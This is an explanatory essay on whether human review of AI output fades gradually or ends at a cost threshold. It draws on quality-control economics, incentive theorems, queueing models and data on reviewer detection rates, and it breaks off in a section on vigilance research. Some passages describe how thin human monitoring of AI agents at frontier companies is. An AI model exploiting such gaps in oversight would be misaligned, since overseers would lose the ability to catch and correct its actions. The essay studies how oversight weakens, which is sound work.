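# Does human review of AI output fade gradually or stop at a threshold?

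## What human review of AI output involves and how it can end

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced and can change it or stop it before it takes effect, or soon after. For example, a doctor reads an AI-drafted reply before it goes to a patient, a programmer reads AI-written code before it enters a product, and a moderator looks at a post that software has marked for removal. Laws and company policies rely heavily on human review. It is expensive because people read far more slowly than AI systems write, so an organisation that uses AI at scale has to decide how much of the output its staff will check.

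There are three main views of what happens to human review as AI output grows and errors become rarer. The threshold view is that review ends abruptly once checking an item costs more than it saves on average. This is in line with the all-or-none rule from industrial quality control, under which the cheapest policy is to inspect everything or nothing. The decay view is that the formal step stays in place but reviewers become less attentive, so review gradually loses its effect. The replacement view is that checking moves elsewhere, for example to AI reviewers, which are models that check the work of other models.

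### The review step and its cost

Review begins when an AI system produces an item, such as a draft, a code change or a decision on an insurance claim. The item joins a queue until a reviewer is free. The reviewer examines it, sometimes against source documents, and approves, corrects or rejects it. Some organisations let items take effect immediately and have people review a selection afterwards. Rejecting an item then means undoing something, and the time that takes matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed. An automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

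The per-item review cost is the labour, delay and lost output that come from having a person check one item. Doctors may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient than writing one themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on Dartmouth researchers' analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. Delay is prominent in work with AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

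Human review reduces output by limiting how much faster AI can make the whole job. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates this limit by dividing the time a task takes by hand by the time a person still spends specifying it, waiting for the draft and checking it. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, the time experts needed to review every output limited the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. Checking alone took more than a quarter of the time the task took by hand, so even a model that never erred would have hit the same limit if someone still read every output.

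### Errors caught and errors escaped

Two quantities determine what an organisation gets for this money. Coverage is the share of items that a person looks at. The detection rate is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a faulty item catches the fault. A fault that passes review, or that nobody reviews, and then takes effect is an escaped error. The quantities combine as follows:

errors caught = items × error rate × coverage × detection rate

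errors escaped = items × error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses a more compact version, with a single detection probability that falls whenever reviewers skip items or read them less thoroughly. Splitting that probability in two is worthwhile because skipping items and reading them less thoroughly leave very different traces.

If a firm's AI system produces 10,000 items a day with a 2% error rate, 200 items are faulty. If reviewers check every item and detect 80% of the faulty ones, they catch 160 and miss 40. The table compares this starting point with three changes.

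| Situation | Reviews on record | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Coverage falls to 10% | 1,000 | 16 | 184 |
| Detection falls to 8% | 10,000 | 16 | 184 |
| Error rate falls to 0.2% | 10,000 | 16 | 4 |

If reviewers check all 10,000 outputs a day and catch 80% of the errors, cutting coverage to 10% would make them miss as many errors as letting detection fall to 8%. The cut in coverage would show in the review log, which would drop to 1,000 entries a day, but the log would look the same if detection fell.

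A manager who sees corrections drop from 160 a day to 16 can't tell from that number alone whether review has weakened or the model has improved, since the last row of the table, where the model has improved, also shows 16. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality. Naito adds that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are the ones reviewers catch. The 184 errors that escape review are found later, if at all, and often by someone else.

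The equation assumes that reviewers pick items at random. If they can tell which items are risky, coverage understates what they achieve. For example, if the riskiest tenth of the items contained half of the errors, reviewing only that tenth would catch 80 errors a day, compared with 16 for a random tenth.

This matters for reading the most extreme coverage figures, which come from the companies that build the leading AI models. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that dedicated human safety review reaches less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside these companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of those. The selection is far from random, so those 50 are worth more than their share suggests. How much more is unclear, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of how reliably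 its human reviewers catch problems in what they review.

Ordinary businesses report much higher coverage, though in vaguer terms. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* reports a 2025 telephone survey in which 84% of businesses using AI said they applied at least some human input or checking to its outputs. In the same survey, 67% called this input significant and 2% said they did none. These figures are self-reported and mostly concern text tools; only 7% of the businesses used AI agents. "Some checking" could also describe reviewing almost any share of outputs and catching any share of the errors.

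### Nominal review

Review is nominal when an organisation records it as done but its detection rate is near zero. Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for a closely related situation, in which the reviewer lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to exercise independent judgment.

In a thought experiment of Lijo's, two analysts each get an AI-drafted brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One reads the draft against the company filings, finds two wrong figures, fixes them and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes without checking anything. Any log would record both briefs as reviewed, and the second analyst would look much more productive.

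Few studies measure detection rates, but in one small simulation, reviewers saw every AI draft and still missed most of the errors. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, as PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it adequately, a detection rate of 25% to 35%, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. A detection rate of around 30% is poor, but the review was still more than nominal. However, a clinic that logged only approvals could not have distinguished that rate from 90%.

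Regulators have tried to define human review so that nominal review doesn't count. In the UK, extra safeguards apply when an organisation makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (updated March 2026) that meaningful involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the outcome, weigh the relevant data, and step in while the decision can still be changed. Ad hoc spot-checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

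A UK firm that cuts coverage to 10% has therefore clearly moved nine in ten decisions into the regulated category. A firm whose detection falls to 8% may have moved all of its decisions there, but someone would have to prove it. This plausibly gives firms a reason to keep coverage at 100% on paper, even if the quality of review falls. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment that accompanies the draft, already describes meaningful human involvement as inconsistently implemented.

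Detecting nominal review requires data beyond the approval log. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, point out that oversight can be overloaded, without anyone noticing, long before a specific failure gets through. They recommend tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each item and the share of outputs that reviewers override. They also recommend planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. Only the planted errors measure detection directly. The other indicators are suggestive, since a reviewer who approves a long contract in four seconds has not read it, but one who spends ten minutes on it may still have missed an error.

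### What would count as abrupt

A fall in coverage is abrupt if it is large, quick, and follows a small change in per-item review cost, error rate or volume. Without the last condition, almost any decline in review could be mistaken for a threshold.

Naito's model provides a baseline in which reviewers have a fixed number of hours and read every item to the same depth. Their coverage is the hours available divided by the hours full review would take. A team able to review 10,000 items a day covers 91% of 11,000 items, 50% of 20,000 and 10% of 100,000. Starting from full capacity, each extra percent of volume reduces coverage by roughly one percent. So a firm whose output grows tenfold and whose coverage drops to 10% has lost most of its review because it didn't add reviewers, without crossing any threshold. If coverage fell from 100% to 10% after output grew by only a tenth, fixed capacity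 could not explain the drop, and a threshold would be a serious possible explanation.

The speed of a decline alone is also a poor guide to whether review fades gradually or stops at a threshold. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. If an office had just enough staff for the earlier volume and tried to examine each month's filings within the month, its coverage would drop to about 37% from one month to the next. The drop would be sudden because the volume of work jumped, not because the office cut back its reviewing at some threshold.

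Nominal review can make a gradual decline look abrupt. Suppose detection in the example firm has slipped from 80% to 8% over several years, and management then abolishes the review step. Coverage drops from 100% to zero in a day, but the number of errors caught drops only from 16 to zero, having already fallen from 160 to 16 during the slow decline. Someone with only the coverage figures would date the end of review to the wrong year and probably blame the wrong cause.

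### One reviewer, one firm, one industry

Review can stop at several levels, and a change that is abrupt at one level may be gradual at the next. A person either looks at a single item or does not. One reviewer may stop opening a certain kind of item. A team may switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets an AI agent act without asking a person to approve each action. A firm may drop review for a whole product, and an industry's average level of review shifts as its firms make such changes at different times.

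An experiment by Lijo found a sharp switch at the level of the individual reviewer, although the reviewer was an AI model. Its task was to check AI-drafted briefs against company filings, and its instructions stated the costs of checking and of missed errors, along with the drafter's true error rate. As that rate rose, the model switched from not checking to checking near the point where the stated costs broke even. People who aren't told these costs explicitly may well behave differently.

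Even if every firm did behave like that, industry coverage could decline smoothly. Suppose 1,000 firms of equal size use the same AI system. Each reviews everything until the system's error rate falls below the firm's break-even error rate, at which reviewing an item costs as much as it saves on average, and then reviews nothing. The break-even rates are spread evenly between 0.5% and 2.5%, because an escaped error costs some firms more than others. If the system's error rate falls steadily from 2.5% to 0.5% over four years, about 250 firms stop reviewing each year, and industry coverage falls in a straight line by 25 percentage points a year. An analyst with only the industry figures would see a gradual decline, even though each firm stopped all at once.

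The result depends on how much break-even rates vary between firms. If they all lay between 1.4% and 1.6%, the same improvement in the AI system would take the industry from full coverage to none in about five months. The rates could plausibly be this close if firms relied on the same vendor's default settings or answered to the same regulator.

Firms seem to vary widely in how much AI output they review. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review all of its content before use, and a similar share said that employees check 20% or less, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. The kind of work explains part of the difference, as respondents in legal and other professional services were much more likely to report full review.

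Correction rates vary widely even within a single profession. The survey *Ambient AI in primary care* found that, among 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up their consultations, 41% correct nearly all of the notes and 16% correct a tenth of them or fewer. Corrections depend on how often the software errs as well as on how closely the doctor reads, so these figures are only a rough sign of different reviewing habits. Still, with this much variation, it is hard to tell from a smooth average whether individual reviewers or firms stop suddenly. Finding out requires records from single firms, teams or reviewers, along with the size and date of whatever changed just before coverage fell.

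## The case for a threshold

The threshold view rests on the all-or-none rule, which applies when the costs of review and of uncaught errors both rise in proportion to the number of items. Under this rule, a small fall in the error rate can move a firm from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming was an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War. His book *Out of the Crisis* (Deming 1989, in the Spanish edition, *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*) describes a factory that buys parts and builds them into a larger product. Deming assumes that a defective part always makes the product fail its final test and that a good part never does.

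Inspecting one part costs k1. If a defective part gets through, the factory pays k2 to take the product apart, repair it and test it again. A share p of the parts is defective, so leaving a part uninspected costs p × k2 on average. The factory has to replace a bad part in either case, so the price of the replacement doesn't affect the comparison. Inspection is therefore cheaper when p is above the break-even error rate, k1/k2.

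This settles whether to inspect a single part. To see why partial inspection loses out, suppose the factory inspects a randomly chosen share f of the parts. The average cost per part is then:

cost = f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2 = p × k2 + f × (k1 − p × k2)

The cost is linear in f. If the error rate is above break-even, the bracket is negative and each extra inspection saves the same amount, so the factory should inspect everything. If the error rate is below break-even, each inspection loses the same amount, so the factory should inspect nothing. Partial inspection is as cheap as the better of these two options only when p equals k1/k2 exactly, because every level of inspection then costs the same.

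One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a faulty circuit cost about $30, so testing would save money only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. Only one or two in 10,000 were. The company spent 30 cents per circuit to avoid less than half a cent in expected repairs. Each set contained at least 60 circuits, so the testing wasted nearly $18 a set, almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

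The rule can also require checking everything. At a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500 on average, so the break-even error rate was 1 in 2,000. About 1 in 1,000 transactions contained an error, so Deming recommended checking every transaction.

### When reviewers miss errors

Deming mentions that in this kind of clerical work a checker may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best. His formula leaves this out. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, reviewing an item saves d × p × k2 on average, and the break-even error rate becomes:

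break-even error rate = k1 / (d × k2)

If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the bank's break-even error rate doubles to 1 in 1,000, which equals its actual error rate, so checking everything, which had looked clearly worthwhile, only breaks even. For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results.

The same formula applies to AI output. Suppose a firm's AI system produces 10,000 items a day, checking an item costs $2, an escaped error costs the firm $100 more than one caught in review, and reviewers detect 80% of errors. The break-even error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. The table shows the firm's combined daily cost of review and escaped errors just above and just below that rate.

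| Policy | Error rate 3% | Error rate 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $26,000 | $24,800 |
| Review a random half | $28,000 | $24,400 |
| Review nothing | $30,000 | $24,000 |

When the error rate falls from 3% to 2.4%, the cheapest policy switches from full review to none. This would count as abrupt in the sense used earlier, since coverage drops by 100 percentage points after a modest improvement in the AI system. Escaped errors rise from 60 a day to 240, even though the system is more accurate. The firm still saves money overall because it no longer spends $20,000 a day on reviewers.

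However, the firm gains little by switching promptly. At an error rate of 2.4%, dropping review saves $800 a day, about 3% of the total cost, so a firm that kept reviewing everything out of habit or caution would barely notice the difference. At 1% it would notice, since full review would cost $22,000 a day and no review $10,000. The rule therefore predicts that the cheapest level of coverage drops abruptly, but not that firms will stop reviewing as soon as they reach the threshold. Deming said that near the break-even point he would inspect everything, because that gathers information fastest.

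A lower detection rate can also push a firm across the threshold. If detection slips from 80% to 60%, the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. A firm whose AI system has a 3% error rate would then find that review no longer pays for itself, even though the system has not improved. A gradual decline in the quality of review could therefore eventually cause it to end abruptly.

### The fixed cost of a review team

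Deming counts only costs that vary with the number of inspections. He leaves out overheads because the factory would pay them whatever inspection plan it chose. That is reasonable if the factory is keeping its inspection department, but a firm deciding whether to have a review team at all can also save the cost of supervisors, training and software.

Suppose these fixed costs come to $5,000 a day. Spread over 10,000 items, they add 50 cents to the cost of each review and raise the break-even error rate from 2.5% to 3.1%. If the team reviewed only a random tenth of the items, each review would cost $7 instead of $2.50, because the same overhead would be spread over only 1,000 reviews. A firm with a dedicated team therefore has a reason to close it instead of shrinking it. The reason is weaker where reviewers also do other work, as programmers who review each other's code do, because much of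 the overhead would remain even if the reviews stopped.

### Why a quick skim may be worth nothing

Instead of reviewing fewer items, a firm could spend less time on each one. A theorem that the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984 suggests that this can be a poor use of time. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) explains that the theorem gives conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero.

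The intuition is that information is useful only if it can change a decision. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, points out that when someone has a limited number of options, each option remains the best over a range of beliefs. Information that shifts the person's beliefs only slightly does not change the choice.

Suppose 3% of items are faulty, releasing a faulty item costs $200, and having a person redo an item costs $20. Redoing an item then makes sense only if it has more than a 10% chance of being faulty. A quick skim flags 30% of faulty items and 10% of good ones. A flagged item still has only about an 8.5% chance of being faulty, so the firm should release it anyway, and the skim takes time without changing any decision. A careful reading flags 80% of faulty items and 2% of good ones, so a flagged item has about a 55% chance of being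 faulty. The firm should redo those items, which saves about $3.90 per item read, before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time.

Chade and Schlee note that, as a result, demand for information jumps when its price changes, and buyers don't purchase small quantities. If reviewers' time becomes more expensive, a firm might therefore go from careful reading to none without first skimming more and more quickly.

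The theorem has exceptions. If releasing an item and redoing it seemed about equally good beforehand, even slight information could change the decision and so would have some value. Whitmeyer also shows that the first unit of information has positive value when people always get the most useful information available for a given amount. A reviewer with one hour can come closer to this by reading ten items properly than by skimming a hundred. So the theorem is a good argument against shallow reading, but it gives a firm little reason to avoid reviewing only a few items, provided that reviewers read those items properly.

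### Delay near full capacity

Per-item review cost includes delay, and delay grows very quickly as reviewers approach the limit of what they can handle. The simplest standard model of a queue, which textbooks call M/M/1, has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is:

time in the system = average review time / (1 − load)

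Load is the share of the reviewer's capacity that incoming work takes up. If a review takes six minutes on average, an item spends 12 minutes in the system at 50% load, an hour at 90% and ten hours at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% requires only a tenth more work. At or above 100%, the queue never stabilizes.

A heavier load can sharply raise the break-even error rate. Suppose each hour of delay costs $1 per item, on top of $2 in labour. Review then costs $3 per item at 90% load and $12 at 99%. With the same $100 errors and 80% detection as before, the break-even error rate rises from 3.75% to 15%. For a firm with a 5% error rate, full review would be worthwhile one month and far too expensive the next if output grew by a tenth.

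Firms could easily reach this range if AI output keeps growing. Naito shows that if the reviewing workload grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the underlying capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

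But a long queue is a reason to review slightly fewer items, and only a weak reason to stop reviewing altogether. In the example, the firm could cut the delay from ten hours to one by letting about 9% of items through without review. The choice becomes all-or-none mainly where a rule or contract requires review of every item and the only way to shorten the queue is to abolish that requirement.

### The cost of rebuilding a team

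A firm that has dismantled its review team would have to recruit and train people to start again, which makes the decision hard to reverse. The economist Avinash Dixit analysed a similar problem in the late 1980s, in which firms pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it. Such firms may neither enter nor leave over a wide range of conditions, and a temporary change can have a lasting effect, which economists call hysteresis.

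In the running example, ignoring overheads, suppose closing the team costs $1 million, rebuilding it costs $2 million, and the firm expects conditions to stay the same for 250 working days. The firm should then close the team only if the error rate falls below 2%, and rebuild it only if the rate rises above 3.5%. Between those rates, it should leave things as they are.

If the error rate falls from 3% to 1.9%, the firm closes its review team. If the rate later returns to 3%, the team stays closed, even though the firm used to review everything at that rate. Uncertainty about future error rates further widens the range over which the firm leaves its policy unchanged, because waiting lets it avoid paying for a change it might soon want to reverse. Switching costs therefore delay the end of review and make a restart less likely. They also give a cautious firm a reason to keep a few experienced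 reviewers, because expanding that group would be cheaper than building a new team.

### A threshold for each task

The most ambitious recent version of the threshold argument is by three economists. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy made up of many tasks, each with a cost to automate and a cost to verify. "Verify" here means that a person checks the outcome. Firms automate a task when AI can do it for less than a human wage. They can afford to verify the result only if the cost of verification, c_H, is below a verification budget, B, which is the most they are willing to pay for safety on that task. The cost of verification is:

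c_H = reviewer's wage × feedback time / reviewer's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether an output was right. It ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Experience is an index of how well reviewers can judge an outcome without waiting for it.

Suppose a reviewer earns $100 an hour and has an experience index of 4. Verifying a task with a two-hour feedback time then costs $50, so a firm with a budget of $60 verifies it. If the index falls to 3, the cost rises to $67 and the firm stops verifying. If the firm keeps using AI for the task, the task is in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable.

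The condition is close to the all-or-none rule. In the earlier example, the most a firm should pay for a check is d × p × k2, which is $2.40 at an error rate of 3% and $1.92 at 2.4%. If that amount is the budget B and the check costs $2, the two thresholds are the same. In the quality-control version, review ends because errors become rare, whereas Catalini and colleagues mostly take the budget as given and let verification become more expensive. As AI takes over routine tasks, junior staff get less practice, so fewer people become experienced enough to check the work. That shortage would also make a dismantled review team harder to rebuild over time.

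The budget depends on what an error costs the firm, which may be much less than what it costs everyone else. If a firm bears only $50 of the harm from a $100 error, its break-even error rate in the running example rises from 2.5% to 5%. Catalini and colleagues therefore argue that stricter liability would raise the budget, and they expect firms to hire expert reviewers where failure is expensive, as in healthcare and finance.

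The model is theoretical, and its core results follow from its assumptions, not from data on what firms check. It takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that human practice declines as AI takes over more tasks. Catalini and colleagues cite evidence of falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This evidence supports that last assumption, but it doesn't establish that reviewers are getting worse or that firms are giving up on review as a result.

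Two other assumptions seem questionable. The formula makes verification burdensome whenever the final outcome is slow to arrive, because the reviewer remains responsible until then. But a person can check the figures in a ten-year investment plan in an afternoon, and that check is useful even if it can't show whether the plan will work. The model also has no separate detection rate, so it can't represent nominal review.

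In the paper's model, human checking time can change, because better monitoring tools can shorten feedback time and training can raise experience. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, instead describes checking time as fixed by biology.

In the paper, each task has its own threshold, so the verified share of the economy falls gradually unless many tasks cross theirs together. Catalini and colleagues also expect expert reviewers to be too scarce to check everything, even at firms that hire them, and they call sampling inevitable.

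### An error rate that nobody is measuring

The all-or-none rule needs a known and reasonably stable error rate. Review is often a firm's best source for that rate, so a firm that stops reviewing AI output may not find out that the rate has changed.

Deming wrote that a factory should skip inspection only if its records show that even the worst deliveries will be below the break-even rate, and that it should still look at incoming material, perhaps skipping some deliveries. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy's guide to the rule, says that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. So the cheapest policy below the threshold, as Deming applied it, was a low level of inspection rather than none.

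This matters a lot for AI systems, because a vendor can update a model and users can start giving it different work. Suppose the example firm stops reviewing at an error rate of 2.4%, and an update then raises the rate to 6%. Without review, errors cost $60,000 a day. With full review, the total would be $32,000. Not noticing the change costs the firm $28,000 a day. Checking 200 items a day costs $400, and the number of errors found would rise from about four a day to about ten, which should be enough to raise the alarm within a few days. (The history of auditing, discussed later, shows how to choose the size of such a sample.)

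For suppliers whose quality swings unpredictably, Deming recommended rules that Joyce Orsini developed in a 1982 doctoral dissertation. When a missed defect costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory tests 200 items from each delivery and inspects the rest only if it finds a defect. The ratio in the AI example is 50, so the rule would apply. At an error rate of 2.4%, however, about 98% of samples would contain at least one error, and the firm would end up reviewing nearly everything. The rule makes more sense for a system whose output is usually almost perfect but occasionally very bad.

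The cost of an escaped error is often even less certain than the error rate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) accepts the logic of Deming's formula but notes that damage to a company's reputation makes up most of this cost and is hard to quantify. If an escaped error in the AI example could cost between $50 and $200, the break-even error rate could be between 1.25% and 5%. Two managers with the same error data could reasonably choose opposite policies. Across an industry, this uncertainty would lead firms to stop reviewing at different times.

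### Errors with a common cause

The rule also assumes that finding one error reveals nothing about the other items. Deming shows that this holds when a process is stable and its defects are independent. Errors in AI output may well not be independent, since a badly written instruction or a flaw in the model can produce the same mistake many times.

Suppose 1% of the day's 10,000 items are faulty and all 100 errors come from one bad template. Once someone notices the template, the firm can correct the whole batch. The error rate is below 2.5%, so under the all-or-none rule the firm reviews nothing, and the errors cost $10,000. Full review is worse, since it costs $20,000 and prevents at most $10,000 of damage. But reviewing 200 random items costs $400 and has about an 80% chance of exposing the template, which saves roughly $8,000 on average. Partial review beats both policies the rule allows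 because the first few reviews are worth far more than the later ones.

Random sampling works less well when errors are extremely rare. Baudin considers a supplier with three known defects in a million parts that delivers 1,000 parts a day. Without sampling, a delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 of the parts raises this to only 99.7%. AI systems with error rates of a few percent are far from this point, but random sampling would find very little in a system that reached it.

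### Costs that don't rise in a straight line

The all-or-none rule also assumes that every escaped error costs the same. Customers may forgive occasional mistakes but leave when mistakes become common. Suppose the first 100 escaped errors each day cost $50 each and any beyond that cost $150 each, with everything else as before. At an error rate of 2.4%, the cheapest policy is then to review about 73% of items, just enough to keep escaped errors down to 100 a day.

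As the AI system improves in this example, the cheapest coverage falls gradually from 100% at an error rate of 5% to 50% at 1.67%. It then drops to zero, because below that rate a review costs more than it saves, even for the $150 errors. Review can therefore decline gradually for a long time and then stop abruptly. If instead the first public failure did most of the damage and later ones added little, partial review would be less attractive than the standard rule suggests.

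### Sorting items by risk

The argument so far assumes that every item is equally likely to be faulty. Deming extends his rule to products with many different parts and finds that each part has its own break-even rate, so a factory may inspect some parts fully and others not at all. A firm that can sort its AI output by risk can do the same.

Suppose the 10,000 daily items fall into three classes: 5,000 low-risk items with an error rate of 0.6%, 3,000 medium-risk items with a rate of 3%, and 2,000 high-risk items with a rate of 6%. The average is 2.4%, which is below the 2.5% break-even rate, so a firm that looked only at the average would review nothing, at a cost of $24,000 a day. If it reviews the medium and high classes, which are both above break-even, its total cost is $17,200 a day. Sorting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 68 cents per item.

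If the AI system then improves by the same proportion in every class, the classes cross the break-even rate at different times:

| Average error rate | Classes worth reviewing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | All | 100% |
| 2% to 10% | Medium and high | 50% |
| 1% to 2% | High | 20% |
| Below 1% | None | 0% |

The single drop of 100 percentage points becomes three steps of 50, 30 and 20 points, spread over a tenfold fall in the average error rate. With more classes, the steps would be smaller and the decline would be hard to distinguish from a smooth one. A regulator that required full review of the high class could prevent the last step without affecting the others.

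The fixed cost of a review team can still make review stop abruptly. At an average error rate of 2.4%, reviewing the two riskier classes saves $6,800 a day, more than the $5,000 overhead from the earlier example. Once the average falls to about 2.1%, the saving no longer covers the overhead. Unless the firm can run the team for less, its best policy is to close it. Coverage then drops from 50% to zero in one step, even though the high-risk items still have an error rate of more than 5%.

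## The case for gradual decay

On the decay view, reviewers stop paying attention long before anyone abolishes the review step, because attention can fall without anyone deciding that it should. Someone with authority has to decide to remove a formal step, and may have to defend that decision to a regulator or a client.

The economic argument for gradual decay is that careful checking is hard to reward when errors are rare. The view also draws on decades of psychological research on how people search for things that seldom appear.

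### Paying people to look for rare errors

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm usually can't see how closely a reviewer reads, so it has to reward results. But when the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets nearly the same results as one who reads carefully. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant therefore rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

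Suppose a firm pays reviewers a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. Checking an item carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $2, and it catches 80% of errors. If the AI's error rate is 2.5%, checking raises the chance of a correct item by only two percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $100 to justify the effort. At an error rate of 0.25%, it must be at least $1,000. The firm pays this bonus on almost every item, because almost every item is correct even without checking.

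This makes review much harder to justify. In the example from the threshold argument, where an escaped error costs $100, review paid for itself at error rates above 2.5%. If accuracy bonuses were the only way to get reviewers to look, review would pay for itself only above about 17%.

Bastani and Cachon expect that some firms may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, or even by preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Others may rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, which would end review.

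Whether someone reviews an AI's answer depends more on their own stake in it than on their firm's. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the person would be right 97% of the time, and the work takes effort they value at $2. The work is worthwhile to them only if being right rather than wrong is worth more than $100 to them. An employee with less at stake will accept the AI's answer, even if a mistake would cost the employer thousands of dollars.

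### Two theorems about accuracy pay

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of the paradox. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. The reviewer chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort means a higher detection rate, q. The final output is then correct with probability:

1 − p × (1 − q)

The firm observes only whether outputs are correct, and it can't pay a negative amount, which rules out fines.

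The first theorem covers linear schemes, such as a fixed bonus per correct item, and reviewers who care only about their average pay. To sustain effort above some chosen minimum, the firm must pay at least:

expected pay ≥ C / p

C is a constant that depends on the chosen minimum. Effort changes the result only on the share p of items where the AI is wrong, so the reward for effort is proportional to p, and the bonus has to grow as 1/p to compensate. Random spot checks don't help, because if the firm verifies one item in ten, the bonus for a verified item has to be ten times as large.

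The second theorem covers any scheme based only on accuracy, including bonuses that rise steeply with a reviewer's score, as long as more correct outputs never reduce the pay. The minimum is now:

expected pay ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

μ describes how much the reviewer values money, and C is again a constant. For a reviewer who values every dollar equally, this general minimum grows much more slowly than the linear one. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the linear minimum rises a hundredfold and the general one doubles. Both grow without limit as errors become rarer.

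The second result covers only pay rules that keep reviewers working at every error rate. A firm that knows its error rate can tailor the rule. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay a bonus only when a whole batch of 1,000 items is correct. A careful reviewer would deliver a perfect batch about 82% of the time, and an idle reviewer about 37% of the time. A bonus of roughly $4,430 per perfect batch would make careful work worthwhile for the reviewer, at an average cost of $3.63 per item, compared with about $2,500 per item under the linear scheme. However, the firm would have to find out whether all 1,000 items were correct, which is what it is paying the reviewer to do.

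Neither theorem covers payment for corrections. A firm can usually see whether a reviewer changed the AI's draft, and it could pay only for changes that prove to be right. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward would have to be $2,500 per caught error, but the firm would pay it on fewer than one item in a thousand, so the average cost would be about $2 per item. But catching an error saves the firm only $100, which is less than the reward whenever the error rate is below 2.5%, the same break-even rate as before. Paying for corrections therefore removes the paradox but not the threshold. Reviewers might also demand extra pay because their income would depend on rare finds.

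Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant sentinel items, which have known errors, and pay reviewers for catching those. (The section on affordable partial review covers how well this works.)

It's unclear how far this applies to ordinary staff. Most reviewers earn a salary, and many care about doing the job well or fear losing it. Losing a job is much like a large fine, which the theorems exclude. Yin and colleagues test their payment scheme on existing survey and protein data, but they simulate reviewers who behave as the model assumes, so the experiments don't show how real people respond.

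### Missing what rarely appears

Reviewers can miss errors even when they are trying to find them. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators overlooked signals late in their watch. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to respond whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

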